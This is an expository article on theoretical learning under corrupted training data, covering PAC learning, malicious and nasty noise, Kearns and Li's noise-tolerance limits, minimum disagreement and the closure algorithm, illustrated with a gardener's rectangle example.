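# Pruning training data in PAC learning as a defence against noisy and adversarial examples

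## PAC learning, corrupted examples and what pruning means

Pruning a training set means deleting suspect examples from it, or giving them less weight, before or while a learning algorithm uses it. (Pruning can also mean removing branches from decision trees or weights from neural networks, which are separate subjects.) The suspect examples may be honest mistakes, such as a mislabelled photograph or a bad sensor reading, or somebody may have planted them to make the algorithm learn the wrong thing. The false examples are not marked, so a rule for deletion will usually throw out some good data and may leave the worst of the bad data in place. Peter Auer's pruning algorithm of the mid-1990s was an early one with a proof, which uses a mathematical model of learning called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

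### The PAC model

Leslie Valiant proposed the PAC learning model in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, introduces it with the example of an adult telling a small child whether each picture in a book shows a dog. The pictures correspond to *instances*, the members of some set X. The true rule is the *target concept*, a function c that labels each instance 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). It belongs to a *concept class* C, the set of rules that the learner considers possible at the outset. Each instance is an independent random draw from a probability distribution D over X. The learner knows C, but neither c nor D. From m labelled examples (x, c(x)), it must produce a *hypothesis* h, its own rule for labelling new instances.

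The *error* of h is the probability that h and c disagree on a fresh draw from D. A PAC learner for C takes as input two numbers ε and δ between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis with error at most ε. It must do this for every target in C and every distribution D.

As Servedio explains, ε allows for rare instances, since a learner that had to be exactly right might need to see every possible instance first. Because D supplies both the training examples and the test, being wrong about instances that almost never appear adds little to the learner's error. The other parameter, δ, allows for bad luck in the training examples. A child could look through a hundred pages and see no dog, and no method of learning can rule that out.

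### A rectangle in the plane

Suppose a gardener records the temperature and humidity of each seed tray, and whether the seeds came up. Suppose also that seeds come up exactly when the temperature and humidity each lie within a fixed range. Each tray is then a point in the plane, and the target concept is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, with positive points inside and negative points outside. The concept class is the set of all such rectangles.

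One way to learn the rectangle is to return the smallest one that contains every positive example. Schapire and Cofer (2018) sketch why this works in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes. On clean data, all positive points lie inside the target rectangle c, so the hypothesis h does too, and it can only misclassify points in the gap between them. If c has probability below ε, so does the gap. Otherwise, we can draw four bands along the inner edges of c, each just wide enough to have probability ε/4. When at least one example lands in each band, h reaches into all four, so the gap fits inside the bands and the error is at most ε.

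What remains is the chance of missing a band. One example misses a given band with probability 1 − ε/4, and all m of them miss it with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/4). The chance of missing any of the four is at most four times that. Setting 4e^(−εm/4) ≤ δ and solving gives

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

For 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), the formula gives a sample size of 176, which does not depend on D.

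That argument depends on the geometry of rectangles. A more general one covers any finite set H of hypotheses. Servedio gives (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) as a sufficient number of clean examples for any learner that returns a hypothesis in H fitting them all. This bound doesn't apply to rectangles, because there are infinitely many of them. For rectangles, a different measure of richness, the *VC dimension* d, roughly takes the place of ln|H|. A concept class *shatters* a set of points if, for every possible labelling of the points, some concept in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

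The VC dimension d of axis-aligned rectangles is 4. Rectangles shatter four points placed at the tips of a diamond, because for every subset of those points, some rectangle contains the subset and excludes the rest. No set of five points can be shattered. If we pick a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point, at least one point is left over, and any rectangle that contains the picked points also contains the leftover point. No rectangle can therefore label the picked points positive and the leftover point negative. The same reasoning gives d = 2n for boxes in n dimensions.

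### Three ways to corrupt the sample

So far every example has been true. Suppose instead that the gardener collects 1,000 records and that the *noise rate* η, the fraction that may be corrupted, is 2 percent. About 20 examples are then false. Their effect on the learner depends on who chooses them and how.

The mildest model is *random label noise*, also called random classification noise, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced in 1988. Each label flips independently with probability η. In the rectangle example, about 20 trays have the wrong label, but every point is still drawn from D. A false positive can therefore appear far outside the rectangle only if D produces trays there.

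In the *malicious noise* model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, each example independently has probability η of being controlled by an adversary, who may replace both the point and its label with anything. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target, the distribution D and the internal state of the learning algorithm. They also intend the model to cover accidental errors, such as those from failing hardware, which may be rare but corrupt the data unpredictably. It would be odd to make no assumptions about D while assuming that the errors are well behaved.

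In the rectangle example, the malicious adversary can put a positive point at a temperature no greenhouse reaches. It can also put 20 positive points on the same spot, or scatter them just beyond the right-hand edge, where they look like ordinary data. But it cannot choose which clean examples its points replace. Those are chosen at random, so the remaining clean examples are still a fair sample from D.

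In the *nasty noise* model of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (*PAC learning with nasty noise*, 2002, first presented in 1999), the adversary sees the whole clean sample before it decides which examples to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with malicious noise. In that comparison, the number of corrupted examples follows the same binomial distribution in both models, so the nasty adversary's only added power is choosing which examples to corrupt. This matters for the gardener because the adversary can look for a strip along the right-hand edge that holds 20 positive points and relabel them all as negative. A narrower rectangle then fits the sample perfectly, and no stray points suggest that it was corrupted.

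In all three models, the learner trains on corrupted examples, but its error is still the probability that it disagrees with c on a clean draw from D. Kearns and Li state explicitly that they do not want a learner that predicts the tainted data.

In most recent machine-learning writing, "adversarial examples" are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to fool a trained model. In the theory of pruning, they are training examples that an adversary supplied, and the test inputs are not tampered with. The use of "noise" also varies. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses it only for models where chance decides which examples can be tampered with. When the adversary chooses the examples within a budget, Diochnos uses the term *data poisoning*. Nasty noise is data poisoning in this sense, although it is still called noise.

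### What a pruning rule has to guarantee

A pruning rule uses a test to choose which examples to delete. The test alone does not guarantee an accurate hypothesis. Proving accuracy requires bounds on how many clean examples the rule deletes and how much harm the remaining corrupted examples can do.

Either bound is trivial to achieve without the other. A rule can remove every false example by deleting the whole training set, which leaves nothing to learn from, or keep all the clean data by deleting nothing, which offers no protection.

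A more sensible rule is to delete both copies whenever the same point appears with both labels. At least one of the two must be false, so the rule never deletes more clean examples than false ones. Blanc and colleagues study a related family of algorithms, whose output does not change when such a contradictory pair is added to the sample. The rule is nearly worthless as a defence, though, because the adversary can avoid placing false points on top of clean ones. Every false example then survives, and even one point falsely labelled positive, far to the right, can stretch the smallest enclosing rectangle to include it. The rule therefore satisfies the first bound but not the second.

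A simple rule for rectangles satisfies both. A learner that knows at most k examples are false deletes the k rightmost positive points, then the k leftmost, the k highest and the k lowest, and returns the smallest rectangle around the positives that remain. With 1,000 examples and 2 percent malicious noise, k = 30 is a sensible choice, since the number of false examples exceeds 30 in only about one in a hundred samples of this size.

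The rule deletes at most 4k examples, so it loses at most 4k clean ones. All positive points beyond the right-hand edge of the true rectangle are false, so there are at most k of them, and they lie further right than any clean positive. Deleting the k rightmost points therefore removes them all. The same is true of the other three sides. Any false positive that survives must lie inside the true rectangle, where "positive" is the correct label, so it does no damage.

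Together, the two bounds limit the true error. The hypothesis lies inside c, and the gap between them contains no surviving positive example. Any clean example that fell into the gap must have been deleted, so there were at most 4k of them, or 120 out of 1,000. The true error is therefore at most about 12 percent, give or take sampling error. A nasty adversary raises this limit to 15 percent, because it may have removed another k clean points from the gap before the learner saw the sample.

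This toy rule shows what such guarantees tend to require. It needs an upper limit on the number of false examples, just as Kearns and Li's definition of learning with errors gives the learner an upper bound on the noise rate. It also depends on the shape of the concept class, since "rightmost" means nothing for an arbitrary set of rules. The fraction of false examples that a pruning rule catches can be a poor measure of how well it works, because what matters is the harm to the hypothesis. Thirty false examples inside the rectangle may be harmless while a single one outside is not.

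### Keeping all the data instead

An alternative to pruning is *minimum disagreement*, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which keeps the whole sample and chooses the hypothesis that contradicts the fewest examples.

This should work under random label noise because, as Diochnos shows, a noise rate below one half doesn't change the expected ranking of hypotheses. Suppose each label is flipped with probability η, and h has error R on clean data. Then h contradicts a noisy example if the label is right and h is wrong, with probability (1 − η)R, or if the label is wrong and h is right, with probability η(1 − R). The sum is η + (1 − 2η)R, which grows with R when η is below one half. At 2 percent noise, the true rectangle contradicts about 2 percent of the examples, and a rectangle with 10 percent error contradicts about 11.6 percent.

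Malicious noise spoils the formula but not the strategy. If at most k examples are false, the true rectangle contradicts at most k, so the winner contradicts no more than k either, clean ones included. For the gardener that is 30 in 1,000, against the 120 of the trimming rule. On accuracy alone, minimum disagreement looks like the better deal, and Blanc and colleagues note that with unlimited running time it is an effective method under both malicious and nasty noise. (There is still a ceiling on the malicious noise that any learner can stand, which researchers worked out from 1985 onwards.)

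The drawback is the running time. For rectangles, it is enough to try those whose sides pass through sample points, but 1,000 examples still give about 250 billion candidates. Cleverer searches greatly reduce this number in the plane, but for boxes in ten dimensions, the same number of examples gives about 10^57 candidates.

Even for some very simple classes, there is probably no fast way to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. A *monotone conjunction* is a rule such as "x1 and x3 are both true", over n yes-or-no variables. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the one with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve a large family of problems that experts believe have no fast solution. Diochnos sets out the proof, which turns a question about networks into a training set. Each of the n nodes in a network is represented by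 a variable. The training set contains one positive example for each node, in which only that node's variable is false, and n + 1 copies of a negative example for each link, in which only the variables at its two ends are false. Each variable in the conjunction makes it contradict exactly one positive example. A conjunction that leaves out both ends of a link contradicts all n + 1 copies of that link's example, which is more contradictions than including every variable would produce. So the best conjunction corresponds to the smallest set of nodes that touches every link, and finding that set is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

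The difficulty varies by class. Diochnos shows that if the target depends only on how many variables are true, a majority vote among examples with the same count finds the minimum in a single pass.

Despite the hardness result, conjunctions are easy to learn from clean data. The learner starts with all the variables and removes each one that is false in some positive example. Servedio describes a version of this elimination method that also handles negated variables and needs only one pass through the data. If a pruning rule can produce a nearly clean sample, the learner can use this fast method instead of searching for the minimum. A nearly clean sample may not be enough, however, because a single remaining false positive can remove a variable that belongs in the target.

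## From 1985: the most malicious noise any learner can tolerate

Leslie Valiant proposed PAC learning in 1984. A year later, in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) allowed for false examples by introducing malicious noise, and adapted his learner for conjunctions to tolerate a little of it. Kearns and Li quote his suggestion that "the learning phenomenon is only feasible with very low error rates", and their own paper, first presented in 1988, largely supports it. They proved that a learner can get its error below ε only if the noise rate is also below ε, however much data and computing time it has.

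### Valiant's learner for conjunctions

The elimination method for conjunctions drops a variable the first time it is false in a positive example, so one false example can remove a variable that belongs in the target. To prevent this, the learner can remove a variable only if it is false in more than a threshold fraction of the positive examples. Kearns and Li credit the result to Valiant without listing the steps, but they prove a similar theorem in full, and the same counting argument works here. For a monotone conjunction over n variables, let the noise rate be at most ε/(4n) and the threshold be ε/(2n).

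A variable that belongs in the target can be false in a positive example only if the adversary supplied that example. On average this happens in at most a fraction ε/(4n) of the sample. The threshold for dropping a variable is twice that, ε/(2n), so with enough examples the learner almost certainly keeps every variable in the target, and its hypothesis then accepts no true negatives. The learner may also keep extra variables, which make the hypothesis reject some true positives. But each variable it keeps is false in at most a fraction ε/(2n) of the positive examples, and there are at most n of them, so the hypothesis rejects at most a fraction ε/2 of the sample. A theorem described below shows that this is low enough to keep the true error on positives under ε.

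With ten variables and ε = 0.1, the learner might take 10,000 positive examples and drop every variable that is false in more than 50 of them. At the tolerated noise rate of 0.25 percent, the adversary controls about 25 of the examples. The learner never identifies these, but it keeps a variable when the evidence against it is rare enough to have come entirely from the adversary. However, the tolerated rate shrinks as the number of variables grows, and is only 0.025 percent with 100 variables.

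### Two targets that produce the same data

Kearns and Li then asked how much malicious noise the best possible learner could tolerate. In their version of PAC learning, the learner requests positive and negative examples separately. The adversary controls the response to each request with probability η, and the hypothesis must have error below ε on the positives and also on the negatives.

Suppose the concept class contains concepts c1 and c2, and that some point u lies only in c1, w only in c2, v in both and x in neither. Nearly every class of interest meets this condition. In the gardener's plane of temperatures and humidities, any two partly overlapping rectangles meet it.

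The proof picks an awkward distribution for each target. If the target is c1, a clean positive example is u with probability ε and v otherwise, while a clean negative example is w with probability ε and x otherwise. If the target is c2, then u and w trade places. The adversary's plan is to make each target look like the other. When the target is c1, it answers requests for positives with w and requests for negatives with u. When the target is c2, it does the reverse. The learner's positive examples then have these probabilities:

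| Point | If the target is c1 | If the target is c2 |
|---|---|---|
| u | (1 − η)ε, all clean | η, all false |
| v | (1 − η)(1 − ε), all clean | (1 − η)(1 − ε), all clean |
| w | η, all false | (1 − η)ε, all clean |

The two columns contain the same numbers if η = (1 − η)ε, which means η = ε/(1 + ε). The negative examples match at the same noise rate, with x in place of v.

For ε = 0.1, this noise rate is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. Out of every 1,100 positive examples, the learner receives on average 100 copies of u, 900 of v and 100 of w. Either the copies of u are false or the copies of w are, and the data are the same in both cases. Collecting more examples only gives a more precise estimate of the same proportions.

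The learner must label u. If it chooses positive, it is wrong on a fraction ε of the negatives when the target is c2, and if it chooses negative, it is wrong on a fraction ε of the positives when the target is c1. The error has to be below ε, so no hypothesis is acceptable for both targets. Because the data don't depend on the target, a learner that succeeds with probability 1 − δ on c1 must fail with at least that probability on c2. A noise rate above ε/(1 + ε) is no easier, since the adversary can pass along enough clean examples to bring the effective rate down to this value.

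This is Kearns and Li's Theorem 1, and they call the technique the *method of induced distributions*. It applies unchanged to pruning. A pruning rule works from the same sample, so it is equally likely to delete the positive copies of w whether they are false or clean. Deleting them cleans the data perfectly if the target is c1, but discards only good data if the target is c2. Deleting contradictory pairs doesn't help either, because the positive and negative copies of u cancel, as do those of w, leaving only v and x, on which the two targets agree.

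Diochnos recasts the proof for the more usual setting in which positive and negative examples arrive in a single stream. The proof needs only two points, one where the concepts agree and one, with probability ε, where they differ. If ε is 0.1, then out of 1,100 examples at the critical noise rate, 1,000 are clean, and 100 of these fall on the second point. The adversary puts its own 100 examples there with the opposite label, so both labels appear equally often and the learner can't tell which concept is correct. To hide the correct concept, the adversary needs only as many false examples as there are clean ones in a region of probability ε.

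Random label noise is far less damaging. Angluin and Laird had shown that fast algorithms can learn some large classes at any noise rate below one half, because random flips leave the correct label in the majority at every point.

### Learners that use only positive examples

Valiant's learner for conjunctions and the learner that returns the smallest rectangle around the positive points both use only positive examples. Kearns and Li's Theorem 2 gives such learners a much lower limit on the malicious noise they can tolerate, and that limit depends on the concept class.

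A class is *positive t-splittable* if it has t concepts c1, …, ct and there are points u1, …, ut and v such that each cj contains v and every one of the u points except uj. Conjunctions over n variables are positive n-splittable. Let cj be the rule "xj is true", let uj be the point where only xj is false, and let v be the point where all the variables are true. Rectangles are positive 4-splittable, with the tips of a diamond as the four u points and its centre as v, since a rectangle can contain the centre and any three of the tips while leaving out the fourth.

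By Theorem 2, if a class is positive t-splittable, a learner that sees only positive examples tolerates a noise rate η of less than ε/(t − 1). To prove it, suppose the target is cj. Let the clean positives be v with probability 1 − ε, and divide the remaining ε equally among the t − 1 numbered points that cj contains. Let every true negative be uj. Whenever the adversary controls an example, it presents uj as a positive. Then uj appears with probability η, and each of the other numbered points appears with probability (1 − η)ε/(t − 1). These probabilities are equal when η is just under ε/(t − 1), and the learner then cannot tell which of the t numbered points is false.

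The learner can't reject all t points, because it would then be wrong on a fraction ε of the positives. It has to accept at least one, and if that one is uj, it is wrong about every negative. If it accepts one point at random and rejects the rest, it fails only one time in t, so the theorem requires δ to be below 1/t.

For conjunctions over ten variables with ε = 0.1, the limit for learners that use only positive examples is about 1.1 percent noise, compared with 9.1 percent for learners that use both positive and negative examples. The counting learner described above is guaranteed to tolerate 0.25 percent, roughly a quarter of the limit, and that ratio hardly changes as the number of variables grows. Valiant's approach is therefore about as good as any that ignores negative examples. For rectangles the limit is ε/3, and trimming extreme positive points nearly reaches it, as the account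 of Auer's algorithm shows.

A few negative examples would have resolved the ambiguity, since nearly all of them would be uj. The adversary in this proof is also weak. Its false positives are ordinary negative examples with the wrong label, so the same limit holds under random label noise. Discarding the negative examples can therefore make an otherwise harmless kind of noise serious.

### What learners can achieve below the limit

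Kearns and Li also proved that minimum disagreement tolerates noise of the same order as the limit, and that the learner does not have to find the exact minimum. If η is below ε/4 and the sample is large enough, any hypothesis that contradicts at most a fraction ε/2 of the positive examples and at most ε/2 of the negative ones is accurate enough.

With ε = 0.1 and 2 percent noise, the target contradicts at most about 2 percent of the sample, because it contradicts only false examples. A hypothesis that is wrong on a tenth of true positives contradicts a tenth of the clean positive examples, or 9.8 percent of all the positive examples, even if it agrees with every false one. A cutoff of 5 percent therefore separates the target from such a hypothesis. For a finite class H, the proof requires (24/ε)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples of each kind, which is about 2,550 for monotone conjunctions over ten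 variables with δ = 0.05.

Given enough data, a learner that finds the exact minimum can tolerate noise up to the limit in Theorem 1. If 50 examples out of 1,000 are false, the hypothesis it finds contradicts no more than 50 examples, and in the worst case all of these are clean. That makes 50 mistakes among 950 clean examples, an error of 5.3 percent. In general this error is about η/(1 − η), and setting it equal to ε gives the limit, η = ε/(1 + ε).

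Below the limit, running time may still be an obstacle to learning, even though information is not. Kearns and Li show that tolerating noise and reducing disagreements are nearly the same problem. If a fast algorithm always gets within a factor r of the fewest possible disagreements, it yields a learner that tolerates noise of about ε/(8r) and is fast as long as ln|H| is modest. Conversely, a fast learner that tolerates noise of ε/r and chooses its hypothesis from the concept class can be used to get within a factor 2r of the fewest disagreements. For conjunctions, a fast learner of this type with a tolerance close to ε would also improve on the best approximation Kearns and Li knew for *set cover*, the problem of finding the collection of sets with the smallest total weight that together contain every element. That approximation came from a simple greedy method.

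Some classes avoid this difficulty. When the label depends only on how many variables are true, the majority vote that Diochnos describes is fast, and Kearns and Li prove that it tolerates noise up to ε/8. For the same class, a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate at most ε/(n − 1).

They also found a way to give some noise tolerance to any fast learner designed for clean data. Let s be the number of clean examples the learner needs to get its error down to ε/8 with probability one half. The method runs the learner many times, each on a fresh batch of s examples. If the noise rate is (ln s)/s, a batch is clean with probability about 1/s. For s = 1,000, the noise rate is 0.69 percent, and about one batch in a thousand is clean.

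After enough runs, at least one clean batch will almost certainly have produced a good hypothesis. There is no direct way to tell which run that was, so the method tests all the hypotheses on another noisy sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. This is a very blunt form of pruning that discards entire batches based on the hypotheses they produce. It also wastes data. By a rough calculation, s = 1,000 requires about 8,000 batches, or 8 million examples, and Kearns and Li's more cautious proof allows for far more.

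The conversion still tolerates much less noise than minimum disagreement. Any learner's s must grow at least in proportion to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, so the conversion can tolerate at most order (ε/d) ln(d/ε). For conjunctions it tolerates (ε/n) ln(n/ε), up to a constant factor. That improves on Valiant's learner by a logarithmic factor, and for large n it also exceeds the most that any learner using only positive examples can tolerate. But unlike the limit in Theorem 1, it falls as the number of variables n rises.

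### How much data it takes near the limit

Theorem 1 rules out learning at a noise rate of ε/(1 + ε), and minimum disagreement works at any lower rate if there is enough data. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues worked out how much is enough in a paper of 1999. An earlier conference version, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, already gives the main result. Let Δ be the distance between the actual noise rate and the limit, so that Δ = ε/(1 + ε) − η. Any learner then needs a number of examples of at least the order

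ε/Δ² + d/Δ.

Near the limit, the first term dominates. Clean examples then outnumber false ones at the disputed point by only a small margin, and detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as much data.

For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, the formula gives about 10,000 examples at 8 percent noise and about 231,000 at 9 percent, ignoring constant factors. The number grows more than twentyfold because 9 percent is close to the limit of 9.09 percent.

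Minimum disagreement can need many more examples than this. When the noise rate is close to the limit, it needs at least dε/Δ² examples on some distributions, up to constants. In the same example at 9 percent noise, that is about 12 million. The conference paper also gives an algorithm for one simple class, all subsets of a set of d elements, whose sample size matches the general lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. Minimum disagreement therefore tolerates as much noise as possible but sometimes uses more examples than necessary. The difference hardly matters when the noise rate is well below the limit, as one would hope it is in most applications.

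### Hypotheses that toss a coin

The limit ε/(1 + ε) applies to hypotheses that give each point a fixed label. A *randomised hypothesis* instead gives each point a probability of being positive, and predicts by tossing a coin weighted by that probability. Its error is the chance of a wrong prediction over both the draw of the example and the coin toss.

In the construction with c1 and c2, a learner could label v positive, label x negative, and toss a fair coin for u and w. Whichever concept is the target, it gets u and w wrong half the time, so its error is ε/2 on the positives and ε/2 on the negatives. Both are below ε, and the learner has escaped the trap. (Kearns and Li remark in passing that all their results carry over to randomised hypotheses. For Theorem 1, that can't be right.)

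A fair coin is the best choice here. If the hypothesis calls u positive with probability p, its error is at least pε on the negatives when the target is c2, and at least (1 − p)ε on the positives when the target is c1. The larger of these is always at least ε/2. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, in general, no randomised hypothesis can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η).

This is why two different ceilings appear in the literature. Solving ε = η/(1 − η) for the noise rate gives ε/(1 + ε), the ceiling for fixed labels. Solving ε = ½ · η/(1 − η) gives 2ε/(1 + 2ε), the ceiling when coin tosses are allowed. For a target error of 10 percent, the first is 9.1 percent and the second is 16.7 percent. For a noise rate of 5 percent, the best guaranteed errors are 5.3 percent with fixed labels and 2.6 percent with coins. (Under nasty noise, the limit for fixed labels is 2η, or 10 percent.)

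Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could approach the lower figure only with a sample larger than the whole domain, using a method based on memorising labels. With a sample of reasonable size, proportional to the VC dimension, they reached six sevenths of η/(1 − η), or 4.5 percent at a noise rate of 5 percent, but even that required solving a hard combinatorial problem. They asked whether a learner could reach half of η/(1 − η) with a sample of reasonable size, and Blanc (2026) proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that it can.

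Blanc's algorithm keeps all the training examples and looks for a randomised hypothesis h. For every concept c in the class, the expected number of mistakes h makes on the examples c labels correctly must be at most half the number of examples c gets wrong. The condition therefore holds for the target concept, even though the learner doesn't know which one it is. If 50 examples out of 1,000 are false, the target gets at most 50 wrong, so h is expected to make at most 25 mistakes on the 950 clean examples, or about 2.6 percent.

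The algorithm finds such an h by building a weighted vote among concepts, starting with any single concept. The hypothesis h favours the majority side more strongly than the vote does. If two thirds of the weight is on "positive", for example, the proof allows h to predict positive with any probability from 75 to 100 percent. In each round, the algorithm finds the concept for which h most violates the condition and adds it to the vote. This search is a minimum disagreement problem with extra weight on the examples that h tends to get wrong. The algorithm stops when h violates the condition by no more than a small allowance for any concept. If α is the error permitted above the optimum, the algorithm needs on the order of d/α² examples and 1/α rounds.

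The running time therefore still depends on minimum disagreement, which is NP-hard for conjunctions. The hypothesis is also more complicated than the target. For the gardener, it would be a blend of majority votes among up to seven rectangles. Blanc proves that a simple blend of concepts from the class cannot always reach the optimal error.

Blanc's result also narrows the scope of the older limit, because the worst case for fixed labels needs a single point, such as u, with a substantial probability. If no point is that common, the learner can toss the coin once for each point, keep the result as a fixed label, and have about the same error as before. A gardener whose readings almost never repeat exactly could therefore get close to 2.6 percent error without randomness in the final predictions.

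## 1987 to 1990: learning by closure, and how one false example breaks it

The smallest enclosing rectangle and the elimination method for conjunctions are the same algorithm applied to two concept classes. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, call it the *closure algorithm* and trace it to a 1987 paper by Natarajan. They use it as a building block for learning rules with exceptions, and Auer later needed pruning for these rules.

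### The smallest concept that fits

A concept class is *intersection-closed* if every finite set of points that fits inside some concept has a smallest concept containing it. That smallest concept is the *closure* of the set, and it is the intersection of all the concepts that contain the set. Three standard examples are:

- **Boxes with sides parallel to the axes.** Two overlapping boxes intersect in a box, and the closure of a set of points is the tightest box around them.
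- **Conjunctions.** The closure keeps every variable that is true in all the points. For (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 1) it is "x1 and x4 are both true".
- **Linear subspaces**, such as lines and planes through the origin. The closure of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is the plane on which the third coordinate is the sum of the first two.

Half-planes aren't closed under intersection, because two of them can overlap in a wedge. You can always add the missing intersections to a class, but Helmbold and colleagues warn that this may greatly increase the VC dimension. For half-planes, the enlarged class contains every convex polygon, so its VC dimension is infinite.

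The closure algorithm returns the closure of the positive examples and ignores the negative ones. On clean data, the hypothesis lies inside the target, as with the rectangle, because the target is one of the concepts the algorithm intersects. The hypothesis therefore never accepts a true negative.

### A handful of points decides the hypothesis

Most of the positive examples have no effect on the closure. A *spanning set* is a subset of the points that has the same closure as all of them, and it is *minimal* if removing any point would change the closure. For a rectangle, a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point are enough, and one point can be two of these.

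A minimal spanning set has at most d points, where d is the VC dimension. The closure of all but one of its points cannot contain the remaining point, or that point would be redundant. So for each point in the set, some concept contains all the others but not that one. By intersecting these concepts, we can exclude any group of points while keeping the rest, and the result is still in the class. The class therefore shatters the set, which limits its size to d.

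Helmbold and colleagues use this to give a short proof that closure learns well. Suppose t clean examples arrive in random order, and the algorithm predicts the label of the last one from the others. It can be wrong only if the last example is a *corner*, a positive point whose removal would shrink the closure. Every corner belongs to every spanning set, so there are at most d corners. Each example is equally likely to come last, so the chance of a mistake is at most d/t. For a rectangle, d is 4, so with 1,000 examples the chance is at most 0.4 percent.

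They left open whether closure also needs as few examples as possible in the PAC sense. *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Auer and Ortner, 2007) proved that on the order of (1/ε)(d log d + log(1/δ)) clean examples are enough for any intersection-closed class, and that (e/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) are enough for many, including boxes. For the gardener's rectangle, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second formula gives 191 examples. *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Darnstädt, 2014) removed the factor log d for every such class, and up to a constant factor no algorithm can do better in general. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives another proof of Darnstädt's bound.

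### Bad data that closure survives

*When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026) considers an adversary who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. Extra positives can only extend the closure algorithm's hypothesis towards the target, and extra negatives do not change it, so the algorithm keeps the guarantee it had from the original clean sample.

The closure algorithm also tolerates one kind of false label. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that train partly on their own past output. In each round, the learner sees either a true label or one from an earlier hypothesis, and it isn't told which. The closure hypothesis only grows, so a point that an earlier hypothesis labelled positive is already inside the current one and changes nothing. The algorithm ignores all negative labels, including recycled ones. Dmitriev and colleagues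 prove that a learner restricted to hypotheses from the class can avoid endless mistakes in this setting only if the class is intersection-closed, possibly after swapping the two labels on some fixed set of points.

A false positive outside the target, however, stretches the hypothesis just as it stretches the smallest rectangle. If it is the only one, it is always a corner, so every spanning set contains it. The property that lets closure learn from so little data also gives a single false point so much influence. Collecting more clean positives doesn't help, because they can't shrink the hypothesis.

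With rectangles, the damage depends on how far away the false point is, but with subspaces even a tiny displacement can add a dimension to the closure. If the target is the plane described above and the false positive is (1, 1, 2.01) instead of (1, 1, 2), the closure of the positives becomes all of three-dimensional space.

### Rules with exceptions

Negative examples could reveal that the closure has grown too large, but Helmbold and colleagues' algorithm uses them for a different purpose. Suppose seeds sprout within a certain range of temperature and humidity, except in a smaller pocket where mould kills them. The target is then c1 − c2, one rectangle with another cut out of it. If the mould could not survive in a still smaller pocket inside that one, the target would be c1 − (c2 − c3).

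A concept of this form is a *nested difference*, and its *depth* is the number of concepts in it. To decide whether a point belongs, we find the first concept that does not contain it. A point outside c1 is negative, a point inside c1 but outside c2 is positive, and the labels keep alternating. If every concept contains the point, we add an empty concept to the end of the sequence. Nested differences of rectangles include staircases and some unions of separate rectangles, so the class is usually not intersection-closed, and closure alone cannot learn it.

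Helmbold and colleagues' *Total Recall* algorithm, which stores every example, learns nested differences one layer at a time:

1. Take the closure of the positive examples. This is the first layer, h1.
2. Keep only the examples inside the layer.
3. Flip their labels, so that the negatives trapped inside become positives.
4. If there are now no positives, stop. Otherwise, take their closure as the next layer and return to step 2.

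The hypothesis is h1 − (h2 − (h3 − …)). On clean data it agrees with every training example and never has more layers than the target. The first layer lies inside c1, as before. Any negative example in that layer is inside c1 but outside the target, so it must belong to c2, which means the second layer lies inside c2. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. For a target of depth p, the chance of misclassifying the last of t examples is at most pd/t, since each layer has at most d corners.

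### A run on eight clean examples

Let temperature and humidity each run from 0 to 20. The target is the square from (2, 2) to (10, 10) with the square from (5, 5) to (7, 7) cut out. The gardener has four positive examples, at (2, 2), (4, 8), (8, 4) and (10, 10), and four negative ones, at (5, 5), (7, 7), (4, 14) and (14, 4).

The smallest rectangle around the positives runs from (2, 2) to (10, 10). The points (4, 14) and (14, 4) lie outside it, so the algorithm sets them aside. The negatives at (5, 5) and (7, 7) lie inside it. After the flip they are the only positives, and their closure is the square from (5, 5) to (7, 7). No original positive lies in that square, so the algorithm stops with two layers. The hypothesis is exactly right because the examples include opposite corners of both squares.

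### The same run with one false positive

Now add a ninth example at (18, 18), falsely labelled positive. The algorithm needs four layers to fit the data:

| Layer | Examples it encloses | Rectangle | Exceptions trapped inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | all five positives | (2, 2) to (18, 18) | all four negatives |
| h2 | all four negatives | (4, 4) to (14, 14) | (4, 8), (8, 4), (10, 10) |
| h3 | those three positives | (4, 4) to (10, 10) | (5, 5), (7, 7) |
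| h4 | those two negatives | (5, 5) to (7, 7) | none |

The first layer now has four times its former area and includes the negatives at (4, 14) and (14, 4), which have nothing to do with the mould. The second layer must expand to cover them, so it also removes most of the true rectangle. The third layer restores that part, and the fourth removes the mouldy pocket, which the second layer removed on clean data.

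The repair is incomplete. The hypothesis is correct at (12, 12), because that point lies in the first two layers but not the third, but it is wrong at (16, 16), because that point lies in the first layer but not the second. The same error occurs all along the outer border of the first layer, except where that border overlaps the target. If readings are spread evenly over the 20-by-20 square, this one false example raises the error from zero to 32 percent.

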